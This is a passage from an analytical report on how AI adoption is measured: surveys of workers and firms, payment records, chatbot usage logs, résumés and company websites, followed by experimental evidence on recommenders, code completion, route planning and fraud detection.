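None of these figures includes older embedded AI, because the question covers only generative AI. Suppose the courier's dispatcher has a route planner that saves her an hour a day. It doesn't generate text or images, so she should answer "no", and the survey then sets her time savings to zero. This is a sensible way to study generative AI, but it makes the 2.2 percent a poor measure of the time AI as a whole saves. The question can also miss generative AI built into other software, such as an email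 program that drafts replies, if workers don't recognise it.

Surveys that ask only about generative AI could miss many workers who use other kinds of AI. Büchel and Monsef (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, used data from Germany's main household panel and found that 37 percent of German employees worked with AI applications in 2020. Almost none would have reported using generative AI then, two years before ChatGPT was released.

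Surveys that ask about AI in general may still miss embedded AI. Gallup asks American workers how often they "use artificial intelligence" in their role, with answers ranging from daily to never, according to eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025). In the second quarter of 2026, 52 percent used it, including 30 percent who used it at least a few times a week and 15 percent who used it daily (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). The total includes people who use AI a few times a year, yet it is only seven points above the RPS figure for generative AI alone. If workers were counting their spam filters and route planners, the difference should be much larger. The most common uses in Gallup's data are writing, research and problem-solving, which also suggests that most respondents had chatbots in mind.

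Workers are often unsure about their employers' AI too. In the same Gallup survey, 47 percent said their organisation had integrated AI tools, and one in five didn't know. That is about twice the share of firms that answered "do not know" in the BTOS in late 2025, perhaps because most workers have no part in choosing the software. Surveys of workers can therefore find more chatbot use than surveys of firms, but give a less reliable picture of the systems employers run.

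### Why German workers report more AI than their employers

The gap between AI use reported by workers and by firms is especially wide in Germany. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper from the economic research institute ZEW, uses a survey of nearly 10,000 employees from the second half of 2024. Sixty-four percent said they used AI tools at work at least occasionally, but only 20 percent used them often or always. Surveys of German firms typically found that between 10 and 27 percent used AI.

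Arntz and colleagues think much of the difference is probably due to informal use, in which employees start using tools on their own. The survey asked AI users to name their most important tool and say whether their employer had introduced it. Only about a third said it had. A third of 64 percent is about 21 percent of all employees, which is within the range that firms report. The match is partly luck, since one figure is a share of employees and the other a share of firms, but it suggests that informal use is common enough to explain the difference.

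The kinds of tools people used fit this explanation. More than 80 percent of AI users worked with text tools, for which the questionnaire gave ChatGPT and the translation service DeepL as examples. An employee can open either in a browser without asking anyone. Tools that produce diagnoses are harder for an employee to bring in alone. About 50 percent of people whose employer had introduced their main tool used such tools, compared with 30 percent of other users. About 45 percent of people with an employer-provided main tool also used AI often or always, compared with 23 percent of informal users.

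Most of this gap therefore seems to come from standalone AI that workers recognise and their firms don't report. Embedded AI may be missing from both workers' and firms' answers. A warehouse worker who knows about the chatbot on their phone but not about their employer's forecasting model would count as an informal user. Arntz and colleagues acknowledge that informal users may also be exposed to AI their employer introduced, because the classification depends only on the main tool.

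Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly by comparing workers' answers with those of their own employers. The researchers can link employees to an earlier survey of their workplaces, but that survey is from 2021 and was mainly about investment during the pandemic, not AI.

The survey questions probably explain part of the gap. The employee survey defined AI and then went through several types of tool with named examples, which tends to help people remember using them. A later survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) found that only 48 percent of people in work used AI there at least occasionally. Use is unlikely to have fallen by a quarter in two years when AI was spreading quickly, so the lower figure more likely reflects different questions and samples. If employees had given similar answers to Bitkom's survey in 2024, the gap would have been smaller.

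Researchers in the United States put less weight on informal use. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute most of the American gap between workers' and firms' reported AI use to the old BTOS wording. Allen accepts that early surveys found considerable AI use without managers' knowledge or approval, but doubts that it is still a major cause of the gap, because executives now report high adoption. That argument is weaker for Germany in 2024, when many workers said that their employer had not introduced their main tool.

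### When nearly everyone is a user

Surveys that ask about "AI" may find too few users, but surveys that ask about a list of products or functions can find so many that the result isn't useful. In 2017 a survey by Northeastern University and Gallup found that 85 percent of Americans used at least one of six products with elements of AI. But 84 percent used navigation apps, so the other five products added only one percentage point. When a survey counts anyone who uses at least one item on a list, the most popular item can largely determine the result.

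By 2024, with a somewhat different list, Gallup's usage rate was 99 percent. It can rise by only one more point, however much AI improves or its use grows. It is also useless for comparing users with non-users, because only about 40 people in the sample were non-users.

Gallup partly avoids this problem by counting products. It calls people "frequent AI users" if they used at least five of the six kinds of product in the past week. But the number of products is a weak measure of how intensively people use them. A delivery driver who followed a navigation app for eight hours a day and used nothing else would not count as a frequent user, even though someone who opened each app once that week would.

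It isn't always clear what should count as use, either. The news outlet Cheddar, reporting on another American poll, notes that people may undercount their use of AI in search because Google automatically puts AI-generated answers above its results. Sanaa Wilson, a 28-year-old from the Los Angeles area quoted in the report, usually skips these answers. A survey that asked whether people's search engines showed AI answers would still count her as a user.

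Function questions work better when researchers ask how often people use each function and publish the results separately. In the German study, daily use of the four functions ranged from 15 to 27 percent, low enough to track growth or compare occupations. Combining the functions into a single rate discards most of that information.

The RPS already collects even more detailed data on generative AI. Workers see the ten most important tasks for their occupation and report which ones they do and which they regularly use generative AI for. Bick and colleagues describe the pattern as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use generative AI, but no task has a usage rate above 70 percent among the people who do it.

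The same method could work for some embedded AI. A survey could ask the courier's dispatcher whether her software proposes the order of stops, for what share of the vans, and how often she changes it. Her answers would measure how much the firm relies on the software, even if she didn't know whether it was AI. Researchers would still need to ask the software's maker whether it uses a learned model or rules written by hand.

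## Payment records, usage logs, job postings and company websites

Researchers can look for signs of AI use in records that firms already produce, such as bills, chatbot logs, job adverts and websites. Unlike surveys, this approach doesn't rely on respondents recognising the AI they use. But researchers still have to decide which bills or adverts count as evidence of AI, and these records often contain no sign of embedded AI.

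Suppose the online shop that sold the running shoes has 40 employees and relies on three kinds of AI. It pays $25 a month for each of ten chatbot subscriptions for its marketing staff. Its office suite of email, document and spreadsheet programs now includes a writing assistant at no extra charge. The company that processes its card payments uses a machine-learning model to check every order for fraud.

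### Payments

Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes a monthly index of the share of its American customers that pay for AI. Ramp identifies these payments from the merchant names and line items on the receipts and bills of more than 85,000 firms. A firm counts as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. The share of adopters was 6.6 percent at the start of 2023. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian 2026) puts it at 56.8 percent in October 2026, when the BTOS adoption rate was about 25 percent.

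Ramp has long argued that the Census Bureau's figure is too low, and it was partly right. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation of why it reworded the BTOS question. In interviews, some respondents first answered "no", but further discussion showed that they did use AI, including "AI tools provided as part of software workflows". The bureau blamed the phrase about producing goods or services, so these respondents may have known they were using AI but thought it didn't count. The new wording closed only part of the gap. In March 2026, four months after the change, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* compared its rate of 50.4 percent with a government estimate of 18.9 percent.

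Ramp's customers are not typical American firms. Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that businesses which choose its software are more likely to adopt AI anyway. Goldschlag argues that without proper reweighting the index can't show national trends. But reweighting by size alone would not bring the index close to the BTOS. In September 2026 the adoption rate was 50.0 percent for Ramp's small businesses, 62.5 percent for medium-sized ones and 65.7 percent for large ones, so any weighted average of the three would be at least 50 percent. In the BTOS, even firms with at least 250 employees averaged only 40.7 percent that autumn. The gap probably exists both because Ramp's customers differ from other firms of the same size and because many firms that pay for AI tell the Census Bureau they don't use it. Separating the two effects would require matching Ramp's customers to their own BTOS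 answers.

The index would count the shop as an adopter because of its chatbot subscriptions, which cost $250 a month, or $6.25 per employee, compared with $16.32 at the median paying firm in October. It would miss the other two kinds of AI. The office suite's bill lists 40 licences and the payment company's bill lists a fee per transaction, so nothing on either bill would lead Ramp's software to classify it as AI. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also warns that the Ramp data leave out free tools and AI features built into other software.

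This omission could be large in Google's case. In December 2025, Ramp's data showed only 4.3 percent of businesses adopting Google's AI, and Ramp cautioned that it was probably missing firms that got Google's Gemini model through Google Workspace, an office suite. Whether the index includes such firms depends on how the seller prices the AI. If the maker of the shop's office suite billed the writing assistant as a separate $5 item, the receipt would show a payment for AI. If it later included the $5 in the price of the basic licence, the receipt would no longer show that payment, even if the staff used the assistant as before.

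Payment records are better at measuring intensity of use, at least for standalone AI. In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Ramp announced in June 2026 that the index would emphasize spending per employee more. In the October figures, the top 1 percent of paying firms spent a median of about $10,200 per employee per month, more than 600 times as much as the median firm. Kharazian calculates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), similarly concludes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

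But spending can understate growth in use when prices are falling. AI companies charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Among the customers whose token use Ramp tracks, spending rose 8.9 percent in the four weeks to 23 October 2026, while the number of tokens rose 37.1 percent.

Some embedded AI appears in these records, but under the name of the firm that supplies it. Customer support teams accounted for 13.3 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8 percent in June. Kharazian suggests they may be building customer service chatbots. If the courier buys tokens to run a chatbot that answers questions about late parcels, the index counts the courier as an adopter, but not the shops whose customers ask the questions.

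### Usage logs

AI companies have records of what people type into their chatbots. Their researchers turn these records into economic data by matching conversations to the tasks that make up people's jobs. Anthropic's first Economic Index, by Handa and colleagues (2025), uses tasks from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes each occupation by the work it involves. A language model matches each conversation to the task that fits it best. If someone in the shop's marketing team asks for a description of a new running shoe, the model might assign the conversation to a task about writing advertising copy. The researchers then add up the matches to calculate each task's share of conversations, and use the task shares to calculate each occupation's share.

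Goldschlag summarises three such studies from 2025. Handa and colleagues found that software development and writing made up about half of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and that 36 percent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, by Chatterji and colleagues, separated messages about work from others and found that writing was the most common work task. At Microsoft, Tomlinson and colleagues studied chats with Bing Copilot, the assistant in the company's search engine. They classified the work activities involved, assessed how much of each the AI could handle and how well it did, then combined the results into a score for how applicable AI is to each occupation. The most common and successful activities involved creating, processing and communicating information.

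The 36 percent figure counts occupations for which the logs contained conversations resembling at least a quarter of their tasks. It doesn't show whether people in those occupations had the conversations, or how many of them use AI. A conversation reveals the task but usually not the user's job. If the shop's owner asks a chatbot to check a lease, the conversation may be matched to a lawyer's task, although no lawyer was involved. The shares also have to add up to 100 percent, so if programmers double their use, the share for writing falls even if people write with the chatbot as much as before.

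No single company's logs cover the whole market. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 56.8 percent paid for some AI. About a fifth of the paying firms (12.0 out of 56.8) were not Anthropic customers, so even a complete study of Claude's logs would miss their paid use. Firms that pay several companies may also use each for different work. If programmers prefer one chatbot and marketers another, neither chatbot's logs will be representative of how the firm uses AI.

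AI that reaches people through another firm's product is even harder to trace. The maker of the shop's office suite may have built its writing assistant on a model from one of the AI companies. The assistant then sends requests to that model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. A study of API traffic would include these requests, which a study of chatbot conversations leaves out, but the AI company's customer is the suite's maker, so the AI company may be unable to tell that a request came from a shoe shop. If the suite's maker runs the model on its own computers, the AI company may have no record of the request.

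The fraud check wouldn't appear in any chatbot log, because nobody has a conversation with it. The payment company keeps its own log, with a score for every order, which could be used to measure intensity of use far better than any survey. But such logs belong to thousands of companies, and few have the reasons AI labs do to publish studies of them. The three studies cover the AI that people talk to, so using them to describe "AI use" in general leaves out most of the older kinds of embedded AI.

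### Job postings and résumés

Firms that build their own AI employ people who describe that work in online profiles. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, searched résumés collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, for the employees responsible for developing AI at each firm, then used language models to identify what each employee's AI was for. Their data run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly cover the machine learning that firms used before generative AI. They found that adopting AI led firms to grow faster in revenue, profits and employment.

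This method can find embedded AI that surveys overlook. A large bank's branch managers may never have heard of its fraud model, but the data scientist who built it will probably mention it on her profile. The method is much worse at finding AI that firms buy. The shop has three kinds of AI but would count as a non-user because it employs nobody who develops AI. The people who built its fraud check work for the payment company, so the method would record that AI at the payment company.

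Hampole and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses firms that outsource AI development, but say it still closely tracks the BTOS and other surveys. This agreement is good evidence that the measure works for AI that both kinds of data can detect. It is little help with embedded AI, because both are likely to miss a shop that bought its forecasting model as part of an inventory system.

Figures they cite from the Annual Business Survey suggest how many firms the résumé method could miss. Among firms that use AI intensively, 49 percent do their own AI research and development, or 77 percent when weighted by employment. About half of these firms, employing 23 percent of the workers, may therefore have no AI developers to find. The method probably misses a larger share of all firms that use AI, because some may not know they use it, and firms that depend heavily on AI have more reason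 to build their own.

Job adverts show which firms want AI skills before they hire anyone, but a firm may never fill the post. Hosseini and Lichtinger (summarised in Goldschlag) classified firms by whether they advertised for "GenAI integrators", people who would bring generative AI into the business, and found that the firms that advertised for them cut junior hiring. By contrast, Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, joined Ramp's payment records to Revelio's workforce data for more than 21,000 US firms and found that employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10 percent and that their entry-level hiring also rose.

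The two studies differ in many ways, including samples, methods and who counts as an adopter. A firm that buys chatbot subscriptions but doesn't advertise for an integrator is an adopter in the payment data and a non-adopter in the job adverts. A firm whose only AI came inside its ordinary software is a non-adopter in both. Neither study therefore strictly compares firms that use AI with firms that don't, which matters if embedded AI also affects hiring.

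Résumé data also go out of date. Revelio takes its data from LinkedIn, which restricted access to the skills on people's profiles in 2021. Garbers and Gregory (2026) use the data for European companies in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms* and note that skills added since then are missing. If a marketer learned to use generative AI in 2024 and listed it as a skill, the data would not include it.

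### Company websites

Garbers and Gregory built their dataset, MAP-AI, mainly from firms' own websites. It covers more than three million firms in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg from 2016 to 2024. They took the web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with an average of about six pages per firm per year. They then gave a language model each page, along with its year, its language and a definition of AI. They instructed the model to answer 1 if it could "reasonably infer" that the organisation was involved with AI, and 0 otherwise, with a short explanation. For firms involved with AI, they used further prompts to classify the kind of AI and the firm's role, such as building AI or using it.

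By this measure, the share of firms involved with AI rose from 1 percent in 2016 to 12 percent in 2024. These firms include investors, consultants and research organisations as well as users of AI. Only 46.6 percent of them fell into the adopter category in 2024, which is between 5 and 6 percent of all firms. But a firm can have several roles, and many firms that develop AI products presumably also use AI.

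The method can detect embedded AI that a manager would not report. The term "AI" doesn't have to appear, and the definition in the model's instructions covers hand-written rules as well as machine learning. A courier that advertises automatically optimised routes on its website could therefore count as using AI with either technique. The listed types of AI include recommendations, demand forecasting and fraud detection.

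However, the researchers told the model to ignore CAPTCHA tests, which check that a visitor is human, and the bot checks of the web security company Cloudflare. Excluding them was sensible because such embedded AI is so widespread that counting it could have made nearly every firm a user, much as navigation apps did in the Gallup polls. The 12 percent figure also depends partly, then, on a decision about which embedded AI is too common to count.

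The rest depends on what firms choose to mention. The shop's website might use a learned model to recommend shoes on the same page that the language model reads. But the researchers keep only the text of each page, so the answer will probably be 0 unless the text describes the recommendations as automatic or personalised. The same applies to the fraud check and the chatbot. If the shop adds a line about its "AI-powered shoe finder", it counts as an AI user, even if the finder is a simple questionnaire about foot width.

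Firms have good reason to add such lines, since AI can impress customers and investors. Garbers and Gregory recognise that firms may exaggerate, but argue from their checks that this is unlikely to matter much. In the main check, two people reviewed the model's classifications of 967 web pages. They agreed with all 480 classifications of pages as not showing AI, and with 428 of the 487 classifications of pages as showing it. If the same 12 percent of positive classifications were wrong across the whole dataset, the share of firms with AI in 2024 would be about 10.5 percent instead of 12.

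This test was easier than it sounds. The reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning before giving their own judgement, which may have inclined them to agree. They also judged only whether the page described AI, so a positive answer based on a false claim would count as correct, as would a negative answer for the shop if its website didn't mention the AI it uses. The perfect score for finding AI (no missed cases) therefore applies only to AI that firms write about.

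Another check compared industries. Those with more AI on their websites also had more AI users in the EU's official survey, with a very high correlation of 0.94. Garbers and Gregory argue that inflated claims would have weakened this correlation, which is true if some industries exaggerated much more than others. But if firms in every industry claimed twice as much AI on their websites as they used, the correlation would not change. Garbers and Gregory also note that industries lie both above and below the line fitted to the data, which they consider inconsistent with systematic exaggeration. A fitted line normally has points on both sides, so this doesn't rule out exaggeration either.

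In another test, on firms that were almost certain to have AI, the model recognised 384 of 385 firms with web addresses ending in ".ai" and 525 of 528 known AI start-ups. These firms advertise AI as their business, so they are about the easiest cases possible and very unlike a shoe shop with a forecasting model in its stock software.

The upward bias is made worse because a firm that has once counted as having AI stays in the count every year while its website remains active. A furniture maker that tried a chatbot in 2019 and gave up on it still counts in 2024. Errors build up in the same way. If the model wrongly flagged 2 in every 1,000 firms each year, and different firms each time, nearly 2 percent of firms would be in the count by mistake after nine years, and some of the measured growth would come from these errors.

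Companies that use AI without mentioning it make the figure too low. Very few accounting and legal firms mention AI on their websites, although their work is among the most exposed to it. Some may not use it, while others may prefer not to tell clients that software reads their documents. Exaggeration is probably the larger error where AI helps to sell something, and omission where it is used in the back office. Nobody has measured which is larger overall, but companies mostly don't mention embedded AI.

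### When the shop cancels its chatbot

Suppose the shop now cancels its ten chatbot subscriptions because the marketing staff have found that the writing assistant in the office suite is good enough. They write as many product descriptions with AI as before, and the payment company still checks every order.

| Source | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | AI user, spending $6.25 per employee | Not an AI user |
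| The chatbot company's logs | Conversations about writing, with no link to shoe retail | No conversations |
| Résumés and job adverts | Not an AI user | Not an AI user |
| Company website | AI user only if the site mentions AI | The same |

The payment records would make it look as if the firm had given up AI, when it had only changed whom it paid. If many firms made the same switch, Ramp's index could fall while AI use rose. Such switches might be one reason for slower growth in paid adoption as more software makers add AI to their products, though no published figures show how often they happen. The shop's manager could also change her BTOS answer to "no" if she doesn't think of the office suite as AI.

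### Sharing customer data with statistical agencies

Goldschlag proposes that AI companies give statistical agencies data on their business customers. The agencies would match these customers to official employer records under their strict privacy rules, much as the Census Bureau already matches firms to public patent records. They could then publish employment and productivity figures for firms that use AI, broken down by how much AI the firms buy.

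For standalone AI, this would solve several of the problems with private data. The official records cover nearly all employers, so the results wouldn't depend on which businesses use Ramp. Matching individual firms would also prevent double counting. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Adding these shares gives 85.4 percent, which is far above the true total because at least 28.6 percent of the businesses paid both. The Census Bureau could also check how many of the firms that answered "no" in the BTOS had bought AI that month.

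Goldschlag also wants the AI companies to agree on a standard way of classifying conversations by task, so that their studies are comparable. A related proposal for a generative AI intensity index would link usage to industries. The AI companies would find this hard alone, because official industry codes describe individual workplaces, while a customer account may cover a whole firm. The agencies have the records needed to make the link.

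The proposal would be much less useful for measuring embedded AI. An AI company's customer list would include the maker of the office suite, but not the shop that uses it. The payment company might not be on any list, because it could have trained its fraud model without buying anything from an AI lab. Employees who use free or personal accounts would be missing too, unless the agencies could link those accounts to employers.

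The Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey for 2025 is set to ask businesses in many industries what they spent on AI. Its sample will be much more representative than Ramp's customers, but the shop's accountant can still report only the $250 that the bills identify as AI. The results are also slow to appear. In mid-2026, the survey's latest available data were for 2023.

The agencies would need data from suppliers to count the shop's other AI. This data would show which products contain AI, which firms buy them and how often those firms use the AI features. The maker of the office suite probably knows how many of the shop's 40 employees opened the writing assistant last month, and the payment company knows how many orders it scored. Both could report this even if nobody at the shop recognised the AI. Agreements with a few large suppliers of office, payment and inventory software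 would probably add more to the measurement of embedded AI than agreements with every AI lab.

Such agreements would again raise the question of what counts as AI. A software company that advertises its product as AI has an incentive to describe it the same way to a statistical agency, so the agency would have to define AI and check some of the products itself. Companies might also refuse to take part or withdraw later. Goldschlag warns of a similar risk with statistics produced by private firms, which can stop producing them when they are no longer profitable.

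## Experiments and company data on recommendation, autocomplete, logistics and finance

A supplier that can count how often its customers use an AI feature can often also find out what the feature does for them. The cleanest way is to switch off or weaken the feature for a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with the rest. If both groups are large, random assignment makes them nearly identical in other respects, so a clear difference in their behaviour is the feature's effect. This works even when users don't know they are using AI, such as viewers who don't realise that a model picks the films on their screens.

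### The comparison case

The result depends on the comparison case, meaning what the other group gets instead. Suppose the courier's vans each drive 100 miles a day when the drivers choose the order of stops themselves. An older planner with hand-written rules cuts this to 90 miles, and a new one with a learned model of traffic cuts it to 87. The new planner saves 13 miles compared with no software, but only 3 compared with the old planner. Both figures are correct, and a company is more likely to publicize the 13, but the 3 is a better measure of what machine learning adds because the courier could have used the old planner anyway.

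Detecting small effects requires very large test groups. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, calculated that if about half of the members in a test keep their subscriptions, Netflix needs roughly 2 million people per group to detect a difference in retention of 0.1 percentage points. Netflix has enough members to run such a test, but a small shop selling running shoes has too few customers.

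Even a huge experiment misses effects on people outside it. A member who likes her recommendations may persuade a friend to join, and the friend was in neither group. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt tried to estimate this word-of-mouth effect from changes Netflix made in one country and not another, but called the estimates "quite unreliable".

### Recommendations at Netflix

Netflix periodically freezes its recommender for a small share of members while it keeps improving the version that everyone else uses. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, which included about 8.6 million subscribers and ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other group got every improvement that Netflix released during the experiment. Aridor, Chou and their colleagues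 all worked for Netflix during the project.

The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37 percent and the number of days people watched something by 0.21 percent. For someone who watches two hours a day, 0.37 percent is about 27 seconds. People also tried 1.2 percent more titles, although the average title suited them about as well as before. Since the control group still had a very advanced recommender, the experiment measures the effect of two months of progress in AI and can't show what would happen without AI.

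For bigger changes, the best evidence is a simulation. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of about 2 million American subscribers over five weeks in early 2025, with roughly 7,000 titles to choose from. In simplified form, their model is:

appeal of a title = fit with the viewer's taste + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance

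In the model, a viewer picks the most appealing title, or watches nothing if that appeals more. The model estimates tastes from what people have watched. The bonus a title gets from being recommended is harder to estimate, because Netflix recommends titles that people would probably watch anyway. But the recommender also includes some random variation, which Netflix uses to learn about tastes, so people with similar histories sometimes see different titles. Comparing their choices shows how much the recommendation itself affects what they watch.

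The researchers then replaced the real recommendations with simpler ones in the model and calculated how often people would watch anything on a given day.

| Comparison case | Fall in engagement | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Titles picked at random | 16% | Simulation |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | 12% | Simulation |
| Matrix factorisation, the approach Netflix used around 2015 | 4% | Simulation |
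| The recommender as it was up to 60 days earlier | About 0.2% | Experiment |

Matrix factorisation is a form of machine learning that predicts tastes from patterns in who watched what, so the 4 percent is the gain from newer AI over older AI. A list of the most popular titles needs no machine learning, so the 12 percent is the closest of these figures to the value of AI in Netflix's recommendations. None of the four comparisons removes recommendations altogether, since even the random version fills the screen with suggestions.

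The simulated figures are less certain than the experimental one. Zielnicki and colleagues checked their model against a real experiment, in which eight groups of about a million users each saw more titles from one category and fewer from others. The model's predicted shifts in viewing correlated well with the actual shifts (0.86). But the experiment changed the recommendations only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, and giving everyone random lists would be a much larger change. The researchers think the real losses would probably be greater than the simulated ones, because people would stop trusting poor recommendations. The losses could also shrink over time if viewers learned to rely on the search box or on friends.

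The two studies' results are also slightly hard to reconcile. Aridor and colleagues note that the two months of improvements they studied produced about 5 percent of the simulated gain for the previous ten years, though two months is less than 2 percent of ten years. Progress may have been unusually fast in early 2025, improvements may overlap so that their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, or the simulation may underestimate the ten-year gain.

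Netflix's best-known figure is much higher than any of these. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in 2015 that the recommender influences about 80 percent of hours streamed, a share Aridor and colleagues still use. That share includes hours people would have spent watching the same title, or another one, without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely people are to watch a title Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51 percent of the difference comes from Netflix recommending titles to people who are already more likely to watch them. The share of activity that passes through an AI feature is therefore a poor measure of what the feature adds.

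Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also thought that personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year. Over the years, the company had reduced its monthly cancellation rate by several percentage points, so subscribers paid for longer and Netflix had fewer of them to replace. Netflix had 65 million members at the time, so the saving comes to about $15 per member per year. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt published no calculation and did not say what they were comparing against. Aridor and colleagues take the comparison to be a return from matrix factorisation to a popularity list.

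Quartz points out that Netflix has not publicly updated the figure, although it now has 325 million subscribers. At $15 per subscriber, the total would be about $5 billion, assuming recommendations prevent as many cancellations as they did in 2015, when Netflix had different competitors. That total would still cover only the value to Netflix. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to estimate the value to viewers, because viewing can increase for several reasons, which don't all imply the same benefit to viewers.

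### Code completion and text suggestions

Autocomplete is easy to test, because researchers can give it to some people and not others while everyone does the same work. The best-known trials are of code completion, which suggests the next lines of a program as a programmer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server as quickly as they could. About half, chosen at random, could use Copilot, a completion tool from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56 percent less than the 161 minutes the others took. The margin of error for that reduction was very wide, from 21 to 89 percent, and most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub. The task was also short and standard, which suits a tool that has learned from millions of existing programs.

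The effect in ordinary jobs seems to be smaller. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and another large company. The firms gave randomly chosen developers access to a completion tool, and those who used it completed 26 percent more tasks. With the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent, so its size remains quite uncertain even with this many developers. Counting tasks can also mislead, because developers who split their work into smaller pieces will seem to do more.

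Trials can also test people's own estimates of the time AI saves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation METR, randomly decided whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved so much since that the slowdown is probably out of date. But the developers' misjudgement is a reason to be cautious about the Real-Time Population Survey's estimate that generative AI saves 2.2 percent of work hours, which also relies on workers' own estimates.

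Word suggestions on a phone keyboard are more deeply embedded than Copilot, which has its own name and price and which programmers know they are using. The benefits of word suggestions are also less clear. Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost-Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, had people copy text on phones that showed suggestions always, sometimes or never. When suggestions appeared more often, people pressed fewer keys and liked the keyboard better, but they typed more slowly, because reading the suggestions took more time than the skipped key presses saved. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (2019), Palin, Feit and colleagues also found that, among 37,000 volunteers, those who used word suggestions typed more slowly than those who didn't, although slow typists may be more inclined to use them.

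A keyboard maker could therefore truthfully report that its suggestions save billions of key presses even if they slow its users down. Its logs would record every accepted suggestion, but not the time people spent reading the ones they didn't accept. The loss would show up only in a comparison with people who typed without suggestions.

More capable writing tools do seem to save time. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. The firms gave a random group an AI tool inside the email, meeting and writing programs they already used. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of work people did, so it is unclear what the firms gained from the time saved.

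### Delivery routes and warehouse robots

The best-known figures on route planning come from the American delivery company UPS. Each morning, its ORION system gives drivers an order of stops for the packages already assigned to them. UPS (2016) expected ORION to save 100 million miles of driving a year. INFORMS (2016), a professional society for operations research that gave UPS its main prize for the system, reported that 35,000 drivers were using it by December 2015 and that UPS planned to extend it to 55,000. UPS said it had saved $320 million by then and expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year at full deployment. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, a journal article, puts the cost of building and deploying ORION at more than $295 million, so the system would pay for itself within about a year of reaching every driver.

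Spread over 55,000 drivers, 100 million miles a year is about 1,800 miles each, or roughly 7 per working day. UPS also expected to save 10 million gallons of fuel. Even at $4 a gallon, that is only $40 million, so most of the savings must come from something else, such as drivers' time and wear on the vans. The total also includes "cost avoidance", the money UPS estimates it would have spent without ORION, and outsiders can't check that estimate.

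UPS calculated all these savings itself, and the annual ones were forecasts. But the baseline is reasonably strict, as INFORMS notes that the savings come on top of those from PFT, an earlier UPS system whose data ORION uses. UPS also tested ORION in the field for about three years before deciding to deploy it fully, according to INFORMS. Drivers deserve some of the credit too because, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, they can change the computed order when they see a way to improve it.

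These savings may not belong in an estimate of AI's value. Ten stops can be put in more than 3.6 million different orders, so trying every order for a full van is impractical. Operations research, the mathematics of planning, has methods for finding good routes without checking them all, and these methods don't have to learn from data. UPS described ORION as an operations research project. Like other route planners that don't learn from data, it seems to count as AI under the Census Bureau's definition but not under the EU's. An estimate of AI's value could therefore rise or fall by $300 million to $400 million a year depending only on which definition it uses.

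Many newer planners combine the two approaches, with a learned model that predicts travel times and an optimisation method that uses the predictions to choose a route. The courier could measure the learned model's effect separately by giving some randomly chosen depots a version that uses simple average travel times and keeping everything else the same.

Amazon's DeepFleet, announced in 2025, relies much more on machine learning. Amazon trained the model on data on robot movements in its warehouses and uses it to direct the robots' traffic. The company said it cut the robots' travel time by 10 percent, presumably compared with its previous traffic software. The effect on costs could be much smaller. If travel takes up a fifth of the time needed to prepare an order, a 10 percent cut shortens the whole job by 2 percent. If the robots already queue at the packing stations, they will arrive sooner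 but wait longer, and the order will take just as long to prepare.

### Fraud checks and third-party AI in finance

A fraud check can fail by letting a thief's payment through or by blocking a genuine customer's. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction*, tried to reduce the second error at a large international bank. From each card's history, they automatically generated 237 measures that might show whether a payment was unusual, then used them in a machine-learning model to detect fraud. On 1.852 million payments not used in training, the model produced 54 percent fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system and would have saved €190,000, or about 10 cents per payment.

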